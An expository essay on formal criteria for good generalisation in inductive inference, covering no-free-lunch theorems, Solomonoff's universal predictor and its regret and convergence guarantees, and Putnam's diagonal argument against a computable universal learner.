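# Formal criteria for good generalisation in inductive inference

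## Predicting unseen cases and judging how well it is done

Inductive inference is reasoning from observed cases to unobserved ones. A doctor who expects a drug to help the next patient because it helped the last hundred is reasoning inductively, and so is a program that sorts today's email based on yesterday's. David Hume argued in the eighteenth century that logic does not guarantee such inferences, since we can suppose without contradiction that the sun will not rise tomorrow, even though it has risen every day so far. Philosophers still disagree about what, if anything, justifies induction. Learning theory, the mathematical study of methods that learn from data, addresses the narrower problem of comparing those methods. This requires a formal criterion, which is a definition of good generalisation precise enough to prove whether a method meets it.

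The best-known proposal is Solomonoff induction, which predicts by combining the predictions of all computer programs, giving more weight to shorter ones. Judging it or any alternative requires two standard descriptions of the learning problem and a few definitions.

### Predicting a sequence

Suppose zeros and ones arrive one at a time, and someone has to forecast each bit before it comes. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) defines a predictor as a rule that takes the bits so far and returns a probability for each possible next bit. A very simple predictor always gives 0 and 1 a probability of 1/2 each, as if a fair coin produced the bits. Laplace's rule of succession uses the earlier bits to set the probability that the next bit is a 1, which is (ones so far + 1) / (bits so far + 2). This probability starts at 1/2 and reaches 9/10 if the first eight bits are all ones.

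The usual penalty for a forecast is the log loss, which is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability that the predictor assigned to the actual outcome. A probability of 1/2 gives a loss of one bit and a probability of 1/4 gives two, while certainty gives zero loss if right and infinite loss if wrong. The total loss over a sequence equals minus the logarithm of the probability that the predictor assigned to the whole sequence, because logarithms turn products into sums. Regret is one predictor's total loss minus another's on the same data. On eight ones in a row, the fair-coin predictor loses 8 bits and Laplace's rule loses about 3.2, so the former has a regret of about 4.8 bits relative to the latter. On 01010101, Laplace's rule loses about 9.3 bits and the fair-coin predictor again loses 8, so Laplace's rule has a regret of about 1.3 bits.

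Many predictors are Bayesian. They start from a prior, which assigns weights to hypotheses before any data come in, and shift weight towards the hypotheses under which the data were more probable. For example, a learner might put weight 1/2 on the hypothesis that a coin is fair and 1/2 on the hypothesis that it always lands 1. After three ones, the always-1 hypothesis has weight 8/9, and the learner assigns probability 17/18 to a fourth 1.

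We will also need two notions from the theory of computation. A function is computable if a program that always halts can calculate its value to any desired accuracy. For example, the function that takes n to the nth digit of π is computable, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no computable function can determine, for every program, whether that program ever halts. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs it on a fixed universal machine, which is a computer that can run every program. A string of a million alternating zeros and ones has low complexity because a short loop can print it, while a record of a million fair coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity close to a million.

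This setting makes no assumption about where the bits come from. In *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) even let an adversary choose them.

### Labelling new cases

Statistical learning theory, which developed around the classification of things like images and documents, starts from a stronger assumption, that observed and new cases are all independent draws from one fixed but unknown distribution (independent and identically distributed, or i.i.d.). *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) illustrates the setting with mangoes. Each mango has a colour and a softness, both numbers between 0 and 1, and a label, good or not. A classifier is a function from colour and softness to a label. A learning algorithm receives a sample of mangoes that the buyer has already tasted and returns a classifier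 for the rest.

Given that assumption, every classifier has a true risk, the probability that it mislabels a fresh mango. The buyer cannot observe the true risk directly, but can observe the empirical error, the fraction of the sample that the classifier gets wrong. The generalisation gap is the difference between the two. If a classifier mislabels 3 of 50 tasted mangoes and would mislabel 10% of all the others, its empirical error is 0.06, its true risk is 0.10 and its gap is 0.04. A classifier that memorised the 50 tasted mangoes and calls every other mango bad has an empirical error of zero, but may well have a very large gap.

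As the memoriser shows, many classifiers fit any given sample perfectly but label cases outside it differently. A learner's inductive bias is whatever makes it favour some of these classifiers over others. The bias can be a restriction, as when a learner considers only straight lines to divide good mangoes from bad, or a preference, as when it allows curves but uses a line if a line will do. A learner with too loose a restriction tends to overfit, which means that it does well on the sample but badly on new cases. Too tight a restriction leads to underfitting, where none of the classifiers the learner considers does well even on the sample.

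### The no-free-lunch count

A learner needs an inductive bias to predict unseen cases, because the data alone give no reason to prefer one answer over another. Suppose an unknown function assigns one of k values to each of n inputs, and a learner has seen its value at m of them. The function can take any of the k values at each of the other n − m inputs, so kⁿ⁻ᵐ functions fit the data. Fixing the value at one unseen input leaves n − m − 1 inputs free, and therefore kⁿ⁻ᵐ⁻¹ functions, whichever value is chosen. Each possible answer for that input is thus equally common among the functions that fit.

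Ebtekar and colleagues work through an example in which a function has 19 possible inputs and 19 possible values, both numbered from 0 to 18. The learner observes that the function takes 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11, and must predict its value at 0. Of the 19¹⁶ functions that fit these observations, exactly 19¹⁵ give each possible answer. A Bayesian who starts with equal weights on all functions still has equal weights on the functions that remain, and so assigns each answer a probability of 1/19. Further observations do not help, and the log loss on each new input stays at log₂ 19, about 4.2 bits.

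Most people would guess 0, because the identity function f(x) = x fits the observations. But so does

g(x) = x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11), which equals x³ − 4x² − 6x + 9 in arithmetic modulo 19,

and g takes 0 to 9. The added product vanishes at 4, 8 and 11 and nowhere else, so the two functions agree on everything observed and disagree on all sixteen inputs that remain.

Family size does not favour the identity over the cubic, because each belongs to a family of 19² = 361 functions. The identity has the form ax + b, and the cubic has the form x³ − 4x² + ax + b. A small family that fits the observations is less likely to have fitted by luck than a large one, but the cubic need not be assigned to the larger family of all 19⁴ = 130,321 polynomials of degree three or less. In either small family, two observations determine a and b, and the third is a test that the resulting function could have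 failed.

The symmetry is exact. Adding (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11) to every function from the 19 inputs to the 19 values matches the functions one to one and leaves their values at 4, 8 and 11 unchanged. It turns the identity into the cubic and the family of lines into the family of x³ − 4x² + ax + b. Fit to the data and the size of families therefore give no reason to prefer the identity to the cubic, or the lines to the family of cubics. Ebtekar and colleagues show that learning theory's finer measures of size, the standard measures of a family's flexibility, are also unchanged by such shifts.

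The second family looks rigged, since its leading terms come from a function built to fit these three observations. Learning theory's guarantees hold only for families that the learner fixed before seeing the data. But a learner who had fixed the cubic family in advance would have the same guarantee as one who had fixed the lines. The two learners differ in a preference that each held beforehand. Preferring low degree also fails as a general rule. The function that rounds an input down to a multiple of ten is very simple, yet low-degree polynomials fit it badly.

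### What the theorem leaves possible

David Wolpert published the first no-free-lunch theorems in the 1990s and concluded that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average. The core of these theorems is a count, which Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, illustrate with three days of oatmeal. Each morning an algorithm guesses from the previous days whether breakfast will be tasty. There are 8 possible histories and 128 possible algorithms. Every algorithm makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three histories, two in another three, and three in the remaining one. This is because each morning exactly one of the two outcomes makes the guess right, so for any algorithm, each pattern of right and wrong guesses occurs in exactly one history. If all eight histories are equally probable, every algorithm has an expected error rate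 of one half.

That "if" carries the whole conclusion. A count of functions is not yet a probability, and to give all histories the same weight is to assume that the past has no bearing on the future. Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue, following earlier critics, that the uniform average describes a world in which nothing can be learned, and it is no surprise that all methods do equally badly there. (Under log loss they do not even do equally badly. The fair-coin predictor loses one bit per step in such a world, while one that always gives a 1 the probability 0.9 loses about 1.7 on average.)

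Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, uses the uniform distribution as a tool for proofs, not as a description of the world. He claims that an algorithm's performance depends on how well it fits the distribution of problems it meets. He adds that pointing out that the real distribution is not uniform does not justify favouring a particular algorithm, because a non-uniform distribution could just as well favour a competitor. That seems right, but Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that Wolpert has never given a reason to suppose that any distribution over learning problems governs the universe, so the claim that all algorithms are equivalent is no better supported than its denial. Both sides accept that data alone imply nothing about unseen cases.

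A weaker statement holds without the uniform average. Any rule that maps data to conclusions does badly in some situation where another rule does well. *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008), a survey of the field, reaches the similar practical conclusion that learning can succeed only if one excludes some of the possible cases.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out that many standard algorithms take two inputs, the data and a model. The model is a set of candidate classifiers that the user supplies and that expresses the user's assumptions. The clearest example is empirical risk minimisation, which picks the candidate with the fewest errors on the sample. If there are N candidates and n i.i.d. examples, its expected true risk exceeds that of the best candidate by at most √(ln N / (2n)), whatever the unknown distribution. With 361 candidates and 1,000 examples, the excess is at most about 0.054.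 An algorithm that picks the candidate with the most errors comes equally close to the worst candidate. This gives a good reason, relative to the model, to prefer minimising errors to maximising them.

Wolpert is unimpressed by guarantees of this sort because they hold the unknown truth fixed and average over samples, whereas a user knows the sample but not the truth. His results and these guarantees are nevertheless mathematically compatible. Sterkenburg and Grünwald show that if one averages uniformly over all problems, and the sample is large for the number of candidates, the best and the worst candidate can both be expected to have a risk close to 1/2, so a guarantee of coming close to the best is useless. The guarantee is useful when the model contains a good candidate, but justifying the belief that a particular model does is a smaller version of Hume's problem. Experience with past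 problems cannot settle this alone, because the same averaging argument applies to them.

### Four kinds of criterion

Generalising well can thus mean several things, and a method can do so in one sense but not in another. Laplace's rule is a simple example.

**Reliability** is success in every world of a stated class, where a world is a process that generates the data. In Sterkenburg's version, a predictor is reliable for a world if, with probability 1, its forecasts converge to the true probabilities. Laplace's rule is reliable for all coins of fixed bias, since its forecasts approach the observed fraction of ones, which converges to the bias. It is not reliable for a world that alternates 0 and 1 forever, because its forecasts converge to 1/2 while the true probability of a 1 keeps alternating between 0 and 1.

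**Optimality** means doing about as well as every rival in a stated class, whatever the data. Suppose the rivals are all predictors that give a 1 some fixed probability θ. Laplace's rule assigns a sequence of n bits with j ones the probability 1 / ((n + 1) × C), where C is the number of sequences of that length with j ones. A rival assigns all C sequences the same probability, and these probabilities sum to at most 1, so each is at most 1/C. Laplace's probability is therefore at least 1/(n + 1) of the rival's, and its regret is at most log₂(n + 1) bits. For a thousand observations, that is under ten bits on any data, including the alternating sequence, where neither Laplace's rule nor its rivals can pick up the pattern. If the class also includes a predictor that predicts alternation, the regret of Laplace's rule on that sequence grows by about one bit at every step.

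Reliability thus depends on an assumption about the world, while optimality depends on the choice of competitors. Ebtekar and colleagues think the choice of competitors is easier to defend, because people know more about which methods they can use than about how the world produces data. Sterkenburg traces a similar thought to the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, who gave up on showing that induction must succeed and instead tried to show that it succeeds if any method does.

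**Efficiency** concerns how fast a method learns. Convergence in the long run doesn't guarantee speed, since a predictor that guesses arbitrarily for a billion rounds and then switches to Laplace's rule is exactly as reliable as one that uses the rule from the start. In the i.i.d. setting, the usual measure is sample complexity, the number of examples a learner needs to reach a stated accuracy with a stated confidence. The bound for empirical risk minimisation instead concerns expected excess risk, which is an average over samples. By that bound, with 361 candidates, about 1,200 examples are enough to bring the expected excess risk down to 0.05, and about 29,000 to bring it down to 0.01.

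**Match** is the fit between a method's inductive bias and the world where someone uses it, which Wolpert calls alignment. Unlike the other three, no one can establish it by studying the method alone. Sterkenburg and colleagues note that theorems in learning theory bound how far a learner falls short of the best classifier in its model, but the judgement that the model contains a good classifier stays informal. If that judgement is wrong, the learner can make many errors. In the 19-value example, a learner who considers only lines needs two observations to settle on one, but if the truth is the cubic, that line is wrong on at least sixteen of the nineteen inputs.

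## Solomonoff's universal predictor and what it guarantees

A learner that considers only straight lines cannot learn a cubic. One remedy is to consider more hypotheses. In a two-part paper of 1964, Ray Solomonoff proposed predicting with a weighted average of all the hypotheses that programs can express. According to the obituary *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926-2009*, he introduced what we now call Kolmogorov complexity as an auxiliary concept while developing this method.

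### Mixing hypotheses

Start with a list of hypotheses μ₁, μ₂, μ₃ and so on. Each gives a probability μᵢ(x) to every finite string of bits x, and each has a prior weight wᵢ, where the weights add up to at most 1. The mixture gives x the probability

ξ(x) = w₁μ₁(x) + w₂μ₂(x) + w₃μ₃(x) + …

and its forecast that the next bit is a 1 is ξ(x1)/ξ(x), where x1 is the string x with a 1 added at the end. As Sterkenburg explains, this is the same as averaging the hypotheses' own forecasts with weights that change over time. After each bit, one multiplies the weight of every hypothesis by the probability it gave to that bit, and then rescales the weights so that they add up to 1.

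Suppose there are three hypotheses: a fair coin with weight 1/2, a source that always produces 1 with weight 1/4, and a source that alternates, beginning with 0, also with weight 1/4. The mixture assigns a first 0 probability 1/2 × 1/2 + 1/4 = 1/2. If the first symbol is 0, the always-1 hypothesis is ruled out and the other two now have weight 1/2 each, so the probability that the next symbol is 1 is 1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 = 3/4. After 01010101, the alternating hypothesis has weight 128/129. The mixture's total log loss is then just under 2 bits, compared with 8 for the fair-coin predictor.

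### From a list of hypotheses to all programs

There are infinitely many programs, but each is a finite string, so we can number them and give each a positive weight. A mixture can therefore contain every computable measure. A measure assigns each binary string a probability equal to the sum of the probabilities of its two one-bit extensions. Solomonoff described this mixture in 1964 and noted that it is not computable.

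Part of the problem is that no program can list exactly those programs that go on producing probabilities forever, for the same reason that no program can solve the halting problem. The solution is to include the programs that fail to keep producing probabilities as well. Solomonoff's paper contained a second construction that does this, although his presentation was not fully rigorous. Leonid Levin, a student of Kolmogorov, supplied the precise framework around 1970.

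The construction uses a universal machine that reads a stream of input bits and writes a stream of output bits, and never takes back a bit it has written. Feed this machine fair coin tosses. M(x) is the probability that its output begins with x. A given program of 100 bits comes up as the first 100 tosses with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰, so

M(x) = the sum of 2^(−length of p) over all programs p whose output begins with x,

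where one counts a program only if no shorter beginning of it already produces x. Short programs contribute the most, and a string that many programs can produce gets contributions from all of them.

Some programs print a few bits and then stop, or compute forever without printing again. If a program prints 01 and nothing more, it contributes to M(01) but not to M(010) or M(011). M(x) is therefore larger than M(x0) + M(x1). An assignment that may lose probability in this way is called a semimeasure. Allowing this loss lets M be lower semicomputable, meaning that a program can approximate it from below. The approximation runs more and more programs for more and more steps, and adds a program's share once its output begins with x. The estimate never falls, but nobody can tell how far it still is below M(x). Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *On Martin-Löf Convergence of Solomonoff's Mixture*,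 explain that Solomonoff mixed over proper measures, and that Levin introduced semimeasures to make the mixture lower semicomputable.

Levin also showed that a program can list all lower semicomputable semimeasures, though with repetitions. This allows a definition closer to the three-hypothesis example, as the sum of the semimeasures ν on the list, each weighted by 2^(−K(ν)), where K(ν) is the length of the shortest program for ν. Wood, Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors*, call it well known that the two definitions agree up to multiplicative constants. So one can think of M either as the output of a machine fed with coin tosses or as a Bayesian mixture. Sterkenburg calls M a Solomonoff-Levin semimeasure. M also belongs to the class it mixes over, which is not true of the mixture of computable measures.

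M's probabilities for 0 and 1 as the next bit add up to less than one, so Solomonoff proposed dividing each by their sum. After a string x, the plain forecast for a 1 is M(x1)/M(x), and the normalised forecast is M(x1) / (M(x0) + M(x1)). Neither is computable. Most results hold for both, but the choice will matter for classification below.

### The regret bound

A mixture dominates a hypothesis if it assigns any data at least a fixed fraction of the probability that the hypothesis assigns. Every mixture dominates its components, and the main guarantee follows from this by a three-line proof.

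1. ξ(x) is a sum of terms that are never negative, so it is at least as large as any one of them: ξ(x) ≥ wᵢ μᵢ(x).
2. Taking minus the logarithm of both sides gives −log ξ(x) ≤ −log μᵢ(x) − log wᵢ.
3. The total loss on x is minus the logarithm of the probability of x, so the regret of the mixture relative to hypothesis i is at most −log wᵢ.

In the example above, the alternating hypothesis loses nothing on 01010101 and has a prior weight of 1/4, so the mixture can lose at most 2 bits, slightly more than it actually lost. The proof doesn't assume anything about the data or require probabilities to add up to one, so it also covers semimeasures. The bound still holds after normalising, which can only raise the probability of the bit that occurs.

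This is a strong form of optimality in the sense of the previous section. The regret of M relative to any one computable predictor stays below a constant however long the sequence goes on, whereas the regret of Laplace's rule relative to the best coin of fixed bias can grow like log₂(n + 1). The constant is larger for predictors with longer programs and also depends on the choice of universal machine.

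Suppose that a 100-bit program prints a certain infinite sequence. Then M gives every initial segment of the sequence a probability of at least 2⁻¹⁰⁰, so its total loss on the whole sequence is at most 100 bits, or about 100 if the program is written for another machine. Each time M gives the right bit a probability below 1/2, its total loss grows by more than one bit, so this can happen at most about 100 times in the whole sequence. M gives the right bit a probability below 0.99 at most about 6,900 times, because each such forecast adds at least 0.0145 bits to the loss.

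Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026), in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, state a bound on the sum of the probabilities that M gives to the wrong bits. For a computable sequence with a description of k bits, the sum is at most k ln 2 plus a constant. This sum is the number of errors someone would expect to make if they guessed each bit at random with M's probabilities, so for k = 100 they would expect at most about 69 errors plus the constant.

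The rival's forecasts can be uncertain. If a 100-bit program assigns probability 0.7 to a 1 every time and about 70% of the bits are ones, it loses about 881,000 bits on a million observations, and M loses at most about 100 more.

### Convergence to the true probabilities

To guarantee reliability as well, we have to assume something about where the data come from. In his 1978 theorem, Solomonoff assumes that they come from some computable measure μ. The data need not be independent, and the source may have memory or change over time, as long as a program could calculate its probabilities.

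Hutter and Muchnik (2007), in *On Semimeasures Predicting Martin-Löf Random Sequences*, give the bound in terms of squared errors. The error at each step is the difference between M's probability that the next bit is 0 and the true probability, both given the bits so far. If M dominates μ with the constant w, the expected sum of the squared errors over infinitely many steps is at most ½ ln(1/w), which is about 0.35k when w = 2⁻ᵏ.

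When μ is the true source, the regret bound also limits how far M's forecasts can be from the true probabilities. No forecast has a lower expected loss than the true probability, so M's expected regret relative to μ is never negative at any step. By a standard inequality, this expected regret, in natural logarithms, is at least twice the squared difference between the two forecasts. The regrets add up to at most ln(1/w) in expectation, so the squared differences add up to at most half of that. If a 100-bit program computes μ, this limit is about 35, and the expected number of steps at which M's forecast misses the true probability by 0.1 or more is at most about 3,500.

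The convergence theorem follows. If the expected sum is finite, the sum is finite with probability 1, so its terms tend to zero. Therefore, for every computable μ, the difference between M's forecast and the true probability tends to zero with μ-probability 1.

The expected number of errors could be low even if there were a small chance of a very large number. Hutter and Muchnik ruled this out. They measured the distance between two forecasts by summing the squared differences between the square roots of their probabilities, so forecasts of 0.5 and 0.6 are about 0.01 apart. For a 100-bit source, the expected number of steps at which M is at least that far from the true probabilities is below 7,000, and the probability of more than 9,000 such steps is less than 1 in 20,000.

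The convergence theorem doesn't apply if no program can calculate the source's probabilities, but the regret bound still holds. Consider a coin whose bias is an uncomputable number. Laplace's rule is computable, so M's total loss exceeds that of Laplace's rule by at most a constant. Over n tosses, the loss of Laplace's rule exceeds that of a predictor using the true bias by at most log₂(n + 1) bits. M's average extra loss per toss, compared with that predictor, therefore still shrinks towards zero. I think this is a good reason to regard the regret bound as the more basic result, since it requires weaker assumptions and implies most of the convergence theorem.

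### When the errors come

The bound limits M's total loss but not when the loss occurs. Suppose a program of 20 bits prints zeros forever, and one of 35 bits prints 2⁴⁰ zeros, about a trillion, and then ones forever. Both predict the first trillion bits perfectly, so their relative weight stays at 2¹⁵ to 1 in favour of endless zeros. If the second program generates the data, M will give another zero a probability close to 1 just when the ones begin. It loses about 15 bits there, well within the 35 that the bound allows.

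If a sequence has a 100-bit program, M's average loss over n steps is at most about 100/n bits, or 0.01 bits after ten thousand steps. But someone using M cannot know whether the next forecast will be bad, and cannot conclude from any number of good forecasts that there will be no more errors.

M does in a sense allow for such switches. Hutter and Muchnik show that after n − 1 zeros, its probability for a 1 is 2^(−K(n)) up to a constant factor, where K(n) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the number n. Round numbers have short programs, so M assigns a much higher probability to a switch after 2⁴⁰ steps than to a switch at a typical step nearby. Suppose a source gives a 1 at step n with probability 1/(2n³), so that an endless run of zeros has a probability of about 0.45. On that run M's forecast converges to the true one, since both go to zero. But at powers of two M's probability for a 1 shrinks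 so much more slowly that it exceeds the true probability by a factor that grows without limit. The theorem is therefore little help in estimating the exact odds of a rare disaster.

### Random sequences on which convergence fails

Convergence with probability 1 allows exceptions with total probability zero, but doesn't identify which sequences they are. The natural hope was that M converges on every sequence that looks typical of its source. Martin-Löf randomness is the standard way to make "typical" precise. A sequence is Martin-Löf random for μ if it passes every randomness test that a program could carry out, such as the law of large numbers. Levin gave an equivalent definition in terms of M, which requires that, for some constant c, M's probability for each initial segment of the sequence is at most c times μ's.

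On such a sequence, the total loss of M always stays within a fixed band around the total loss of μ, because domination limits how far it can rise above and randomness limits how far it can fall below. This bound alone does not prove that M's forecasts converge to those of μ. The total can stay within the band forever while individual forecasts keep departing from μ's, with a gain at one step offsetting a loss at another. A standard textbook contained a proof of convergence with this gap.

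Hutter and Muchnik proved that there is a universal semimeasure (a lower semicomputable one that dominates all the others) and a sequence α, Martin-Löf random for a fair coin, on which the semimeasure's forecasts do not converge to 1/2. They build α bit by bit. The nth bit is 0 if M gives the resulting string a probability of at most 2⁻ⁿ, and 1 otherwise. Either way, the first n bits have an M-probability of at most 2⁻ⁿ, which is the fair coin's probability for them, so α is random.

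Next, they construct a semimeasure ν that spreads its probability over the strings that come before α in alphabetical order. Whenever the next bit of α is 0, every continuation with a 1 comes after α, so ν gives the 0 a probability of 1. A weighted average of M and ν is again universal. If the forecasts of M converge to 1/2 on α, the forecasts of the average do not, because ν keeps a substantial share of the weight at infinitely many of the steps where it gives 0 a probability of 1. At least one of the two universal semimeasures therefore fails to converge to 1/2 on α.

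This left open whether a better choice of mixture would avoid the problem, which would have been a reason to prefer that mixture. In 2013, Lattimore and Hutter showed that every universal mixture fails to converge on some sequence that is random for a fair coin. They left open whether some universal semimeasure that is not a mixture does better. Saarinen's master's thesis, *Limits of Solomonoff Induction* (2025), extends Hutter and Muchnik's argument, and one of Lattimore and Hutter's, from the fair coin to other computable measures that satisfy a boundedness condition.

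This seems to be a limited problem for Solomonoff induction, though Saarinen calls it a further blow to its status as a gold standard. Tossing a coin forever has probability zero of producing one of these sequences, and the regret bound still holds on them. Some semimeasures do converge on all Martin-Löf random sequences. Hutter and Muchnik construct one, but it is not universal, and according to Lattimore and Hutter nobody knows how fast it converges.

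### Learning labels when the inputs follow no rule

Many learning problems do not look like sequence prediction. In *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011), Rathmanner and Hutter, who think Solomonoff arguably solved the problem of formalising induction, argue that classification and regression can be recast as sequence prediction. For classification, one writes down each input followed by its label, and uses M to predict each new label from the sequence so far.

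The recasting is easy, but it makes the guarantee much weaker. Bauwens and Kuznetsov give the example of telling black-and-white films from colour films in video files. The rule is simple, but any realistic probability distribution over films is enormously complicated. Solomonoff's bound applies to the whole sequence, so it depends on the combined length of a program for the films and a program for the labels. If the films take a billion bits to describe, the bound allows hundreds of millions of units of squared error and does not rule out that they fall on the labels. The bound does not apply if the films do not come from a computable distribution.

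A toy version has the same difficulty. Suppose the odd bits of a sequence are arbitrary and each even bit repeats the bit before it, as in 00 11 00 00 11. A computable predictor that gives every odd bit a probability of 1/2 and every even bit a probability of 1 loses one bit per pair, and M's total loss is at most a constant more. If the odd bits are fair coin tosses, no predictor can expect to lose less than one bit on each toss, so M's expected loss on the even bits is at most that constant. If a program generates the odd bits, the whole sequence is computable and M's total loss is again bounded. The hard cases are those where the odd bits have some structure that M can partly exploit. M then loses less than the computable predictor on the odd bits, and the regret bound allows it to lose correspondingly more on the even bits.

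*Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (Hutter, 2009) listed it as unknown whether Solomonoff's method works for selected bits, meaning the predictable bits of a sequence whose other bits may be arbitrary. *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* (Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane, 2011) showed that the answer depends on normalisation. Its result concerns a computable rule that looks at the bits so far and either predicts the next bit or abstains. If the rule predicts infinitely often on some infinite sequence and is never wrong, then the normalised forecast for the correct bit converges to 1 on the occasions when the rule predicts, whatever the other bits are. The rule has to predict or abstain on every initial segment of that sequence, but not on every possible string.

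Without normalisation, M's forecasts can fail even on a very simple pattern. Lattimore and colleagues construct a sequence of repeated bits on which M's probability for the repeated bit does not converge to 1. They use strings after which most of the weight belongs to programs that print nothing further, so M's probabilities for 0 and 1 are both small. The correct bit's probability still stays above a positive constant on this sequence, and dividing both probabilities by their sum corrects the forecast. Normalising does not make the forecasts harder to approximate, because the unnormalised ones are already only limit computable, meaning that a program's successive approximations converge to them but may rise or fall along the way.

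The positive theorem gave no rate, and its proof relies on a result that its authors knew only from private communication. Bauwens and Kuznetsov could find no public version of that result. The 2026 paper uses a different proof and obtains rates for the normalised forecast. When a k-bit program decides which strings fit the pattern, the bound covers the positions where the pattern fixes the next bit. For every exponent γ greater than 1, the sum over these positions of the wrong bit's probability raised to the power γ is at most of order k^(2γ) 2^(γk). Since the sum is finite, these probabilities must go to zero, which confirms the convergence.

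The proof uses a game in which two players, Alice and Bob, each gradually distribute a total probability of at most 1 over strings. Alice puts hers on strings that break the pattern. Bob tries to keep so much on the strings that obey it that Alice's share remains small by comparison, and Bauwens and Kuznetsov give him a computable strategy for doing this. If Alice's moves copy the successive approximations to M, Bob's replies add up to a lower semicomputable semimeasure. M must dominate this semimeasure, so M also assigns enough probability to the strings that obey the pattern. The domination constant is roughly 2⁻ᵏ, which produces the exponential factor in the bound.

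For a pattern with a 100-bit program and γ = 2, that factor is about 10⁶⁰, whereas Solomonoff's bound for a source with a program of the same length is about 35. Bauwens and Kuznetsov do not know whether a polynomial bound holds for patterns in general. They show that the plain sum of error probabilities, with γ = 1, has no constant bound for some patterns. Within N bits, this sum can reach the order of log N / (log log N)², and it never exceeds the order of k² 2ᵏ (log N)² (log log N)². The lower bound rules out a suggestion by Lattimore and colleagues that the sum might be at most a constant multiple of the rule's complexity.

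Classification is easier than predicting patterns in general. Suppose a k-bit program computes the label of every input within some fixed computable time limit. Then, for any inputs in any order, the sum over all labels of the error probability to the power γ is at most of order k^(1+γ) (log k)^(2γ), where the constant depends on the time limit. For γ = 2, the bound is k³(log k)⁴. Each correct label to which M gives probability 1/2 or less adds at least 1/4 to this sum, so the number of such labels is also at most of order k³(log k)⁴, however complicated the inputs are. The improvement comes from a single strategy for Bob that works against all the candidate classifiers at once. Its construction mimics the halving algorithm, which predicts by majority vote among the rules that have made no mistakes.

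Even here, the total log loss on the labels can grow without limit. For the classifier that labels everything 0, there are inputs for which the error probabilities over N labels add up to at least the order of log N / (log log N)² for infinitely many N, and the log loss at each label is at least 1.4 times the error probability. A predictor avoids this if it takes the inputs as given and mixes only over rules for the labels. The three-line proof then applies to the labels alone, and the regret relative to a k-bit classifier is at most about k bits. Bauwens and Kuznetsov also note that the sum of errors stays below a constant if one replaces M's conditional probability with a version designed for this kind of online task. Much of the difficulty comes from using one mixture to model both the inputs and the labels.

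All of these results concern rules that fully determine the label. Lattimore and colleagues left open what happens when the labels are partly random, as when human labellers sometimes make mistakes.

### Inputs unlike those seen

Even the best of these bounds applies to errors on the inputs that actually arrive, so we can infer little from it about how the predictor would answer a new kind of input.

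In the example of functions on 19 values, suppose that the inputs 4, 8 and 11 keep arriving in some order, each labelled with its own value. The identity and the cubic both predict every label. If the identity has a program of 20 bits and the cubic one of 30, the identity starts with about a thousand times the cubic's weight. That ratio is the same after a million labels, because the data eliminate many other functions but fit these two equally well. If the input 0 then arrives for the first time and the true function is the cubic, M gives the correct label, 9, a probability of roughly a thousandth, assuming that the two functions hold most of the remaining weight.

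The bound permits this mistake, which adds about 10 bits of loss, because it allows about 30 bits in total. Averaged over a million labels, 30 bits is negligible, but all of that loss may fall on the few inputs that differ from the rest. M's prediction at 0 depends on which function has the shorter program, and so on the prior and the universal machine. The no-free-lunch count therefore applies even to a mixture over all programs.

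A bound on total errors still holds when the distribution of cases changes, unlike the guarantees of statistical learning theory. If a buyer who has tasted only soft mangoes starts to receive hard ones, a mixture over rules for the labels will misjudge a limited number of them and then get the rest right, provided the buyer keeps tasting. But a buyer who has to order a whole shipload of hard mangoes based on one forecast discovers the error too late to correct it.

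## Why no computable predictor is universal

No program can compute M, so nobody can use the predictor that has these guarantees. No computable predictor offers similar guarantees with a larger constant, though that would be enough for most purposes. In 1963, a year before Solomonoff's paper, the philosopher Hilary Putnam published an argument that shows this. He was criticising Rudolf Carnap's inductive logic.

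### Putnam's two conditions

Carnap wanted a formula for the degree to which evidence confirms a hypothesis. Putnam treated such a formula as the design of a learning machine, and asked whether any machine could be the best possible one. Sterkenburg, in *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine*, sets out the argument as a conflict between two conditions:

1. The method detects every computable pattern. If a program generates the sequence, then from some point on the method always gives the correct next bit a probability above 1/2.
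2. The method is computable.

No predictor is both computable and universal, because for any computable predictor, a program can generate a sequence that the predictor fails to learn. At each step, the program calculates the predictor's forecast from the bits so far and adds the bit with the lower probability, or a 1 if there is a tie. The sequence is therefore computable, but the predictor never gives the correct next bit a probability above 1/2. Its log loss is at least one bit at every step, while a predictor that follows the same program has no loss.

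A program may be able to calculate a forecast only to within some margin, so it cannot always recognise a tie. The argument still works if the program calculates the forecast to within 0.01 and adds the bit with the lower estimate to the sequence. The predictor then gives that bit a probability of at most 0.51 and loses at least 0.97 bits per step.

Logicians call this a diagonal argument, after Georg Cantor's proof that every list of infinite digit sequences leaves one out. Cantor built the missing sequence to differ from the first entry in the first digit, the second entry in the second digit, and so on.

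### The sequence that defeats Laplace's rule

Laplace's rule gives a 1 the probability (ones so far + 1) / (bits so far + 2). Before any observations this is 1/2, a tie, so the first bit is a 1. The probability of another 1 is now 2/3, so the second bit is a 0. With one of each, the probability returns to 1/2 and the third bit is a 1. That raises the probability to 3/5, so the fourth bit is a 0, and the sequence continues 101010…. The rule loses one bit on each 1 and slightly more on each 0, for a total of about 1,005 bits over a thousand rounds. A predictor that assigns probability 1 to this alternating sequence loses nothing.

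Adding the alternating predictor to the mixture does not solve the problem. Suppose it and Laplace's rule start with weight 1/2 each. The mixture gives a first 1 the probability 3/4, so the new diagonal sequence begins with a 0. This eliminates the alternating predictor and leaves only Laplace's rule, and the sequence continues with a 1 and then 1010… forever. The mixture again loses at least one bit per round on a sequence that a short program can print. Ebtekar and colleagues, who defend Solomonoff induction, concede that adding more and more such predictors greatly increases the computation time, and that there is always another predictor relative to which the regret is infinite.

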